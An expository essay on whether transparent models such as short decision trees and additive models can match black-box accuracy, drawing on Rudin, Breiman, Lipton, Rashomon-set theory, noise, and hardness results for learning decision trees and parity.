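# Transparent models, black-box accuracy and neurosymbolic AI

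## Transparent models, black boxes and symbolic reasoning

A transparent model, also called an inherently interpretable model, is a predictive model whose computation a person can read and follow. Like most predictive models, transparent models are built with machine learning. A program fits a formula or a set of rules to past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and a lender then applies the result to new applicants. A short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no tests, is transparent, and so is a sum of a few simple curves. A black box is a model too large or complicated for a person to follow from input to output, even with full access to it. Large neural networks are the usual example. They consist of millions or billions of learned numbers, and an engineer can print out every one and still not know why the network made a particular prediction.

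Judges, doctors and lenders have to answer for their decisions, so they have good reason to want a model that someone can check. But a model simple enough to check may be wrong more often. Can transparent models predict as accurately as large neural networks when the input has many features? If not, would combining a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning produce a model that is both accurate and readable?

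Accuracy here means accuracy on new cases. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe the standard way to measure it, which is to hold back some data from training, have the trained model predict it, and average the distance between the predictions and the true values. They count a trade-off as genuine only if it is impossible to satisfy both aims at once and the choice is hard, with each option better in some respect. If a readable model predicts as well as the black box, there is no trade-off.

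### What makes a model transparent

Here is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this rule in data from Florida, though it looks like a rule of thumb. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* to show how small a machine-learned model can be.

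Most models are harder to classify, because "transparent" has several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three of them.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation by hand in reasonable time. A person could easily do this with the arrest rules.

*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A large tree can have this property even if nobody could hold all of it in mind.

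*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, training provably converges to a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Researchers still use this scheme. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it when choosing models to compare, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but there seem to be exceptions. If a bank strips the column names from its data and fits a tree with three tests, anyone can work through the tree with a pencil. The tree is still not decomposable, because nobody can say what a test like "column 7 exceeds 0.4"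 means.

Algorithmic transparency is of little use to someone refused a loan. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its label. The procedure is very clear, but if similarity depends on a thousand features at once, knowing the procedure does not tell the applicant what counted against them.

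A model from a simple family isn't necessarily transparent. Lipton points out that a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough terms, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin avoids a general definition and calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or true to the structure of its field. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones whose output need only rise as a certain variable rises. A model at the looser end may match a neural network's accuracy and still be too complex to work through by hand, so the meaning of any report that "interpretable" models do as well as black boxes depends on how strictly its authors used the word.

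Rudin also counts secret formulas as black boxes. One is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Judging by its documentation, people could understand the model if its owner published it. Opacity of this kind, which publication would remove, has no bearing on whether a model must be complex to be accurate.

### Explanations made afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box that a separate method produces after the model is trained. It may be a sentence, a set of similar past cases, or a small linear model that imitates the black box near one case. For images, it is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. These explanations are attractive, Lipton notes, because they leave the black box unchanged and so don't reduce its predictive performance.

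Post-hoc explanations may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the black box could replace it. An explanation can also match nearly all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. For example, most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation model that used race could reproduce many of the same predictions. It would then wrongly attribute a defendant's prediction to race.

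This argument works best against explanations that are themselves predictive models. Other explanations can be partial but true. Someone who establishes that a network's output never depends on a certain input column has learned something about the network without building a replacement for it. But a partial explanation may leave out what the reader wanted to know. In an example that Rudin reproduces, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. They show where in the picture the evidence lies, but not how the network uses it.

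### Features, and what it means to have many

An input feature is one measured quantity that a model receives. A credit application might have about twenty named features, such as income, debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains logistic regression models on features like these and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Each feature also means something by itself, so a loan officer who knows only that an applicant has missed six payments already knows something about the risk.

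A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 features, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. No single value means anything alone. The red value at row 90, column 117 may belong to a dog's ear or to the sofa behind it, and moving the camera slightly changes most of the values even though the photograph still shows the same dog. A weighted sum of these values is about as simple as a formula can be, but it would still be unreadable because it has 150,528 weights and people don't think in pixel values.

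So a high feature count can pose two different problems. A hospital's table might have two thousand columns, each a test or diagnosis that a doctor would recognise. A program has to search for the columns that matter, and if ten suffice, the finished model is short and readable. In an image, no ten pixels will identify a dog, because the information lies in patterns across thousands of pixels. A readable model can use these patterns only after something has turned them into concepts, meaning properties with human names such as "has a red wing". Some image networks contain a layer for this purpose, called a concept bottleneck, through which every prediction must pass.

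Analysts can also turn a table with few features into one with many, as the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recommended. For example, 30 variables and their products, with up to four multiplied together, make about 40,000 features, each of which may hold a little extra information. Accuracy can rise, but few people have an intuition about the product of four blood tests. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform comparably with deep networks, and that this engineering makes them less decomposable. A fair comparison therefore has to count feature preparation as part of the model.

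### From Breiman's dilemma to Rudin's objection

The belief that accuracy and simplicity conflict owes much to the same essay by Breiman. He had helped to invent CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and he knew that people liked them. In the late 1970s he had studied delays in criminal cases and shown a large tree to Colorado judges. One test in the tree linked "District N" to longer delays, and as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

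His preferred alternative was the random forest, which grows perhaps a hundred trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and lets them vote. He compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets. Six of them give the flavour:

| Data set | Features | Error of single tree (%) | Error of forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
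| Glass | 9 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| DNA | 60 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because the votes of a hundred trees are too complex to trace. He called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He advised seeking accuracy first and trying to understand the result later.

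The figures support a narrower claim than the slogan. On the diabetes data, the forest gained barely a percentage point. The gap does not simply grow with the number of features, since it is wider for the letters data, which has 16 features, than for the DNA data, which has 60. The only simple model in the comparison is a CART tree. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so an accurate small tree may still exist even if CART does not find it. She acknowledges that Breiman lacked the computing power to search for one.

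Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, later charted this conflict for prospective bidders on an explainable AI programme that the US defence research agency DARPA was preparing. The chart plotted prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The slides included the word "notional". Gunning and Aha used the same word in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, when they wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Rudin considered the chart a prime example of the myth that accuracy and explainability must conflict. Its axes have no units, and its points did not come from an experiment. She also doubted that anyone could fairly compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

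In a 2019 journal article, she argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She says that for structured data with meaningful features, complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference in performance once analysts have prepared the data properly. An interpretable model can even end up more accurate, she adds, because people who understand its output can find and fix faults in the data. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

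Rudin admits that finding the best small model is a hard computational problem and takes people who know the field. She also grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there without loss of accuracy. By 2025 she was distinguishing problems by how noisy they are. In many tabular datasets, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and Rudin argues that the Rashomon set (all the models in a class whose error is close to the best) is then usually large enough to contain a simple model. She concedes that enormous neural networks dominate on problems without this noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Much of the remaining dispute is about how far her claim about tabular data extends to other kinds of data.

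### Symbolic and sub-symbolic computation

People who want models to be both accurate and readable on images and text often turn to symbolic reasoning, an older kind of AI. Symbolic reasoning is computation on explicit symbols by stated rules, as in logic, search or an ordinary computer program. The rule "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" works for any three names, and a reader can check each use of it. Sub-symbolic computation works on learned numbers that have no assigned meaning. In a neural network, each unit holds a number, multiplies it by the strength of a connection and passes the result to other units.

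Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguishes symbols from sub-symbols. Symbols refer to things in the world, and programs manipulate them as wholes. Sub-symbols are the activities of individual units in a network. They are finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use, and they take part only in numerical operations. A single symbolic step, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many of these operations, which is one reason why examining a network unit by unit explains so little.

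Early AI was mostly symbolic. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections with about 450 hand-written rules, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha write that such systems could show a trace of their inference steps, but that these traces did not give users the understanding they needed and the systems proved too brittle for the real world. Learned models such as deep networks perform well but are opaque.

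A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with symbolic rules. In software that checks invoices, for example, a neural network might turn the scanned page into symbols (a price, a quantity, a tax rate), and a program would then calculate the total by rules that an accountant can read. The network handles the perception, which hand-written rules failed at, and the reasoning can still be inspected. This appeals to researchers who want both accuracy and readability. But the accountant can check only the program's part of the work. If the network reads a 7 as a 1, the total will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, and the trace will not show how the mistake happened. The symbolic part can also become unreadable if it has too many rules.

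### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Researchers can use theory to work out when a simple, accurate model should exist and when a large number of features must force a trade-off between transparency and accuracy, but these conclusions hold only where real data meet the theory's assumptions. Benchmark comparisons on tabular data measure the accuracy gap between transparent and black-box models directly, across many data sets, but only where the columns already have meanings. For images and text, researchers have to build interpretable parts into a network and measure how much accuracy it loses. Applied studies in medicine and credit can show whether a small gap on a benchmark stays small when records are messy and mistakes harm people.

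All of that evidence rests on the assumption that a model with the right form is readable. Only experiments with people can test whether seeing inside a model helps them predict its output or catch more of its errors. Tests of neurosymbolic systems have to establish both whether the answers are right and whether the intermediate symbols mean what their names suggest.

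## Why theory expects simple, accurate models on noisy data

A mathematical argument for Rudin's claim about tabular data starts from Breiman's observation that many data sets can be fit by many different models with about the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. He used it to criticize statisticians who assumed that one well-fitting model showed how nature works. Rudin and her colleagues argue that if a great many models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

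### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this hunch into definitions and theorems. Choose a class of models F, such as all decision trees with seven levels of tests. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, where loss measures how bad a prediction is, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest L. The Rashomon set with margin θ is then

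R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set holds every model whose training error is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the size of R(F, θ) divided by the size of the model class F, where size is a count if the class is finite and a volume if it is continuous.

An artificial case shows why this share might matter. Take 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and draw 526 of them blindly. The chance that every draw misses the good ones is about 0.99 to the power 526, or half a percent, so the small collection almost certainly contains a good model. Real classes of simple models are not random draws, however, and the main theorem relies on closeness instead of luck. It compares a complex class F₂ with a simpler class F₁ and makes these assumptions:

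- Every simple model also belongs to the complex class.
- The training cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The loss has an upper limit and changes smoothly. If two models lie a distance d apart, their losses differ by at most K × d for some constant K.
- For every model in R(F₂, θ), some simple model lies within distance δ of it.
- R(F₂, θ) is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning some model g together with every model in F₂ within distance δ of g.

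The conclusion takes one step. Some simple model f₁ lies within δ of g, and everything that close to g is in the set, so f₁ is in the set:

‖g − f₁‖ ≤ δ, and { f in F₂ : ‖f − g‖ ≤ δ } ⊆ R(F₂, θ), so f₁ ∈ R(F₂, θ)

If the set contains B non-overlapping balls, it contains at least B different simple models. Their training error also predicts their error on new cases fairly reliably, because the possible gap between the two errors depends on the complexity of F₁, not F₂.

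This result depends mostly on the closeness assumption. If Kδ is no larger than θ, the simple model nearest to f* has a loss within θ of the best, so it belongs to the Rashomon set however small that set is. A large set provides more simple models to choose from, but it cannot make up for a simple class that is far from the good complex models.

Rudin illustrates the theorem with polynomials. A large enough ball around a high-degree polynomial will include some polynomials of lower degree, which are smoother and easier to read. She concludes that a strong Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together, but says this holds only where simple functions approximate complex ones well. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data, and finding the simple model can be computationally hard even when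 it exists.

### Where noise comes in

Nothing so far explains why a Rashomon set should be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to noise in the outcome. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on events that no column records, such as whether they find a job. Clerical errors add to the randomness. (Noise is not the only cause. As *VAR* (2025) notes, a limited amount of data also makes ties between good models inevitable.)

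The simplest version of noise flips each yes-or-no label with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. A model that is wrong on a share p of the clean labels is wrong on a share p(1 − 2ρ) + ρ of the noisy ones. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, its error rises from 10% to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
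2. Higher variance allows a larger gap between error on the training data and error on new cases. In the authors' bound, the main term grows with the standard deviation of the loss and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test on data they held back, and they respond by restricting the model class. They might allow only shallower trees, for instance. When the authors added noise to four real data sets, the tree depth that did best in such tests fell.
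4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, because each extra level of a tree creates bad trees faster than good ones. The authors prove this for trees with yes-or-no features, provided that every leaf of a good tree is right by a clear margin and that there are enough useless features. On 19 data sets they found that the ratio fell as the class grew more complex.

The ratio rises in the last step because the class shrinks. The set of good models does not grow, since a smaller class cannot contain more of them than the larger class it is part of. To test whether noise enlarges the set, Semenova and colleagues kept the class fixed at sparse trees with four levels and flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets. The number of good trees rose on average. They concede that this link rests mostly on experiments and not on tight bounds. The two papers also differ in the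 loss they use. The existence theorem needs a smooth loss, while most of the noise results use the number of errors, which jumps when a prediction changes.

The analyst's restriction also matters because of how the set is defined. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) points out that Semenova, Rudin and Parr define it by fit to the training data, whereas other definitions use performance on unseen data. A tree deep enough to memorise every noisy training case has no training error, so a sensible rule with 30% error would fall outside any narrow margin, even if it predicted new cases better. The argument therefore works only once the analyst has excluded such trees.

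How much simpler can a model get? In 2024, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, gave a formula for models trained with a penalty on size. Suppose a program picks the tree that minimises L + λ × (number of leaves). Random flips turn the error L into (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ. The added ρ is the same for every tree, so it does not affect the choice, and dividing what remains by 1 − 2ρ gives

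L + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × (number of leaves)

At 30% noise, the penalty for each leaf is therefore two and a half times as large as on clean data. Adding noise to data on re-arrest and credit default reduced the number of leaves in the best trees, roughly as the formula predicts. Boner and colleagues report that trees with four to ten leaves reached black-box accuracy on eight data sets of this kind.

The formula assumes that every case is equally likely to be flipped by noise, and it describes an average over many possible sets of flips. The authors approximated that average by combining 250 noisy copies of each data set. An analyst has only one copy, and if it is small, the best tree for it may differ from the formula's prediction.

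### An example with 250 loans

Suppose a lender has set aside 250 past loans for testing. With clean labels, a complicated rule gets all of them right and a simple rule gets 240 right. Now let chance flip some of the outcomes. The expected numbers of errors are:

| Share of flipped labels | Errors, complicated rule | Errors, simple rule | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
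| 10% | 25 | 33 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 50 | 56 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 75 | 79 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 100 | 102 | 0.8 |

The lender can compare the two rules only on the ten loans where they disagree. At 30% noise, the complicated rule will be right on about seven of them and the simple rule on about three. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the lender has no good evidence that either rule is better. If the lender treats models within two points of each other as equally good, noise has moved the simple rule into the Rashomon set.

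But the complicated rule is still better, and a larger test would show it. With 10,000 test loans, the rules would disagree on 400, and the complicated rule would be expected to match the recorded label on 280 of those and the simple rule on 120, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Noise multiplies the accuracy gap by 1 − 2ρ, which shrinks it but doesn't eliminate it. The simple rule also benefits because the lender must learn both rules from noisy labels, and a complicated rule gives the program more ways to fit the flipped labels by mistake.

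### The check on 52 data sets

In 2019 Semenova and colleagues looked for these patterns in 52 public data sets, 38 for predicting categories and 14 for predicting numbers. The 38 had between 3 and 784 features, mostly 15 to 25. The researchers trained five kinds of model on these, including logistic regression, CART trees and random forests. Since nobody can measure the Rashomon set of all five kinds together, they estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees with seven levels by sampling 250,000 trees at a time.

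Where the ratio was large, all five methods came within about five percentage points of one another, and all did nearly as well on new data as in training. The methods sometimes also agreed when the ratio was small. The paper suggests that this may be partly a measurement problem, since strongly correlated features make the ratio look smaller than it should.

A "large" share of good models meant about 10⁻³⁷ percent. A seven-level tree that can choose among 20 yes-or-no features at each of its 127 tests can be filled in about 10¹⁶⁵ ways, so even that share would leave about 10¹²⁶ good trees. But blind draws like the 526 above would almost certainly miss them, so the argument depends on simple models lying where the good ones are.

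The margin θ was also wide, at five percentage points. On Breiman's breast cancer data, the single tree and the forest would count as equally good under that margin, though the tree made twice as many mistakes. The paper reports similar results with other margins.

They then plotted the lowest error in each class (horizontal axis) against the logarithm of its Rashomon ratio (vertical axis), for trees of one to seven levels. The points formed the shape of the Greek letter Γ. As the trees deepened, the points first moved left along the top, with error falling while the ratio stayed level or rose. Then error stopped improving and the ratio dropped steeply. The corner, which they call the Rashomon elbow, marks the simplest class that fits about as well as the most complex one. It came at four levels on one data set and at one level on another.

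All 52 data sets showed this curve or part of it. The downward part is partly a matter of arithmetic, because each extra level multiplies the number of possible trees. How early the error stops falling is more informative. The 14 numerical data sets provide little evidence about large numbers of features, because the researchers first reduced each set to three composite features and then fitted polynomials. They also warn that seven-level trees may be a poor stand-in for other models on images.

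This evidence is correlational. In slides on the 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues write only that larger ratios "correlate with" the existence of simpler models. Two of the five methods, logistic regression and CART, are already simple, so when all five do equally well, the analyst has found a simple, accurate model without measuring any ratio. The theory helps explain that result and gives a reason to search for an even simpler model.

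### Where the argument runs out

A simpler model in these theorems is not necessarily one that a person can understand, because Semenova, Rudin and Parr measure simplicity by the size or flexibility of a class of models. In the blind draws, the "simple" class is simple only because it contains just 526 arbitrary models, and each could be as complicated as the other 99,474. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) also notes that "simple" has different meanings in different parts of machine learning. To reach Lipton's simulatability, someone has to choose an F₁ whose members people can work through and show that it comes close enough to F₂.

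Rudin chooses simple models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, including carefully optimised trees and generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature. This set is broader than the linear models and CART trees she thinks Breiman had in mind. For example, a GAM can let the predicted risk of re-arrest fall with age and then level off, while a linear model must change it by the same amount for every year of age.

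A Rashomon set can also be large without containing a single readable model. For neural networks, the exact set is generally infeasible to compute, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the good models found by training the same architecture repeatedly with different random choices. There may be many of these models, but all of them are black boxes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead restricts the set during training by forcing every model to express its output through a fixed library of concepts.

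Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, and she counts language and computer vision as non-noisy. She says complex networks have made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

The argument needs both noise and features from which simple models can approximate complex ones, and tables often provide both. Noise alone is not enough. Predicting the next word is noisy by her definition, because a sentence can continue in many ways, yet enormous networks do it far better than any model that fits on an index card. Predicting a patient's survival from a scan is noisy too, and that noise shrinks the differences between models, but it does not bring a short formula over pixels close to a good image model.

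Even then, having many good models has a drawback. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) argues that when the Rashomon ratio is large, the model an analyst ends up with reflects random variation in the data rather than a stable signal. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies how this affects individuals. Two courts could adopt short, equally accurate rules that make opposite predictions about the same defendant. Each court could explain why its rule gave that prediction, but not why it used that rule instead of the other. Rudin does not claim that readable models reveal causes, and she recommends other methods for studying causes.

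The closeness assumption also becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. Semenova and colleagues cite an approximation result for replacing a smooth function of d features with N flat pieces, much as a decision tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many pieces with two features and 10²⁰ times as many with twenty.

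## Why theory expects many features to make transparency costly

Having many features can cause four problems for a transparent model. The model may need an enormous number of pieces. It may need extra terms for combinations of features. A good small model may exist but take too long to find, and the model someone does find may be too long to read. Neural networks have some of these problems too, and only the problems they avoid count in favour of black boxes.

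### The number of pieces

Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the quantity to predict never changes by more than the largest change in any single feature. Such a function is Lipschitz, meaning there is a limit on how steeply it can change. The simplest model is a lookup table, which cuts each feature's range into intervals of width ε and stores one number for each cell. The error stays below ε, and with d features the table needs about (1/ε)^d cells. At ε = 0.1, two features need 100 cells and ten features need 10^10. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

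Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the same construction to show that (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits are enough to describe such a function, up to a constant, where L is the steepness limit and δ the permitted error. This step is standard as long as d stays fixed. (Rao drops a factor that itself grows with d.)

Most Lipschitz functions of many features need long descriptions in any notation, not just in a table, as a counting argument shows. Dividing the space of ten features into cells 0.25 wide gives 4^10 cells, or about a million. In each cell, the function can either rise or dip by 0.125 at the centre, which gives about 2^1,000,000 possible functions. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no single approximation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own description, and most of these descriptions must be about a million bits long.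 With two features, the same argument requires only 16 bits.

The argument holds for any notation, including the weights of a neural network. Rao derives the same (L/δ)^d growth for networks with one hidden layer. If a function is known only to be Lipschitz, a black box has no advantage over a table.

Rao also tries to prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable, claiming that any k-bit description has a worst-case error of at least about L/2^(k/d). A constant function is a counterexample, because a very short program reproduces it exactly. The proof assumes that a k-bit program can divide the space into at most about 2^k flat regions, but a short program that rounds one feature to a thousand decimal places produces far more. Even if the bound were correct, it would require d × log₂(L/error) bits, which grows only in proportion to d. For ten features and an error of L/10, that is about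 33 bits. Rao's proof therefore does not establish the exponential growth, although the counting argument does.

The exponent can also be smaller than the number of features. Rao shows that it is ten if the data lie near a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 1,000 features. This makes the description far shorter, but the ten directions along the surface may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

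### Combinations of features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs among d features, so 23 features have 253 pairs, while 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Someone who wants to add a few two-feature terms to a GAM has to choose them from these pairs. If none of the 1,000 features interact, a statistical test that wrongly flags one pair in a hundred will still flag about 5,000 pairs.

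A shortcut that considers only features that predict the outcome on their own can miss the interaction entirely. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two features is "yes", a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). If each feature behaves like an independent, fair coin toss, knowing one of them leaves the outcome at even odds.

CART relies on this shortcut. It is a greedy algorithm, meaning it picks the test that looks best now and never revisits the choice. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) found that when XOR is hidden among d independent yes-or-no features, the number of training cases a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with d, while the number the best possible tree needs grows only with the logarithm of d. They also cite a proof that a network with one hidden layer can learn XOR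 from roughly d cases.

So a network can find a pattern that CART misses, even though a four-leaf tree would express it perfectly. Random forests are black boxes too, but they fail in the same way as CART because they consist of greedy trees. Greedy trees can learn many other interactions without this problem. They need only about log d cases for functions like x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each new term brings in at most one new feature. If a feature in a hidden interaction also has a weak effect of size α on its own, a greedy tree needs at least about 1/α² cases, or 10,000 for an effect of 0.01. Tan and colleagues admit that real data sets are unlikely to have the independent, evenly split features they assume.

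### The search for a small model

Greedy algorithms are popular because a full search takes so much computation. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) counts about N × D possible tests for N cases and D features. A hospital table with 1,000 patients and 2,000 columns therefore has about two million possible tests for the top of a tree. A tree with three full levels has seven tests, so there are about 10^44 ways to choose them.

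In 1976 Hyafil and Rivest proved that one version of the search for the smallest decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Koch, Strassle and Tan showed in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (2024) that the search stays NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any constant factor.

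Kobourov, Löffler and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees*, gave an exact algorithm that takes up to about n^(2d+1) × d steps for n cases and d features. For 1,000 cases, that is 2 × 10^15 steps with two features and 10^64 with ten. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, the exponent must grow almost in proportion to d for any algorithm. The proof uses data whose smallest tree is large. For a tree with s tests, another of their algorithms takes roughly (s³d)^s × n steps. With 20 features, the factor multiplying n is about 160 million for three tests and 10^43 for ten. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025), in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, proved that tree size remains an obstacle even when every feature has only two values.

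These are worst cases, and real data may be easier. In *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024), Koch, Strassle and Tan proved, under a standard assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a tree even slightly better than guessing, even when a small perfect tree exists. They concede that all such results depend on the least favourable distribution of cases, and that programs such as XGBoost, which combine many weak trees, succeed in practice at the task they proved hard. Harviainen and colleagues looked for the best possible change to a single test in trees built by ordinary greedy methods on common benchmark data, and found that the improvement was usually small. The experiment gives no evidence that greedy trees are badly wrong, although a much better tree of a different shape could still exist.

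The proofs described so far apply only to methods that output a tree, so a neural network might still learn the same data easily. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can learn all small decision trees from examples, even if it outputs a black box. This result concerns worst-case data and assumes that a certain problem about noisy equations, on which much of modern cryptography relies, is as hard as cryptographers think. Training methods can still differ on particular patterns, such as XOR, that one method finds and another misses.

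### Models too long to read

Reading, unlike the search, is a problem only for transparent models, because nobody expects to read a black box. A linear model with 5,000 named features is decomposable in Lipton's sense because each weight has a plain meaning, but nobody can take in the whole sum. A GAM with 1,000 features and every pairwise term would have 499,500 two-feature plots. Viewing each for one minute would take 347 days without a break.

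Showing only the largest terms does not always help. Suppose ten terms each add 0.3 to an applicant's score, and 5,000 others each subtract 0.001. The top ten add 3 and the rest subtract 5, so a reader who saw only the top ten would wrongly conclude that the terms raise the score overall. Adding features to a sum will eventually make it unreadable, but finding where that happens requires experiments with people.

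### Parity

The parity function shows how much the difficulty of making a model transparent depends on the way the model is written. It takes k bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd.

A decision tree that computes the parity of k bits needs 2^k leaves. Changing any bit changes the answer, so every path through the tree has to test all k bits. With 20 bits the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and with 30 it has more than a billion.

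An additive model cannot represent parity at any size. With two bits, its scores always satisfy

score(0,0) + score(1,1) = score(0,1) + score(1,0)

because each side contains the same four contributions. To get parity right, both scores on the left would have to fall below some threshold and both on the right above it, which is impossible if the sums are equal.

A small neural network with k hidden units can compute whether the number of 1s among k bits is odd. The first unit switches on if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second and keeps alternating, so it is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. A program needs only one line to add the bits and check whether the total is odd.

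All three working versions compute the same function, but a person could understand the program at once and the network after a short explanation, and could not understand the million-leaf tree. So transparency depends on the language a model is written in as well as the function it computes. Adding a column to the table can also change that language. A tree with 21 leaves can handle 20 bits if the table has a column for the number of ones, and a single test is enough if a column records whether that number is odd.

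Parity is an extreme case of a more general effect. Koch and colleagues proved that if trees with s leaves make large errors on a function, then trees with s^r leaves make large errors on the XOR of r independent copies of it. The required tree size multiplies with each copy, while a program that calls the same routine r times hardly gets longer.

A suitable language can also make the search easier. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how a program can learn parity quickly from error-free examples by treating each one as a linear equation and solving the system. But someone has to suspect parity before choosing this approach. A general-purpose network may struggle even though a small solution exists. One method that Tan and colleagues cite needs about d^(k−1) examples to learn the parity of k bits hidden among d, or a billion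 for four bits among 1,000.

### Where a network gains an advantage

The exponential bound applies to every kind of model, so a network can be much smaller than a table or tree only if the target has structure that the network can use. One such structure is composition, in which the outputs of simple functions become the inputs of others.

Eight features can be combined into one answer by seven two-input functions in three layers. Four functions each combine a pair of features into one number, two more combine those four numbers into two, and the last combines those two into the answer. If each is a Lipschitz function of the kind above, errors add up across the layers, so a total error of 0.1 allows about 0.033 per layer. Each function then needs a table of 30 × 30 = 900 cells, and all seven need 6,300 cells, compared with 10^8 for a single table over the eight original features.

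A layered network can compute intermediate results and build on them, but an ordinary decision tree can test only the original features. For example, seven two-input XORs can compute the parity of eight bits, while a decision tree needs 256 leaves.

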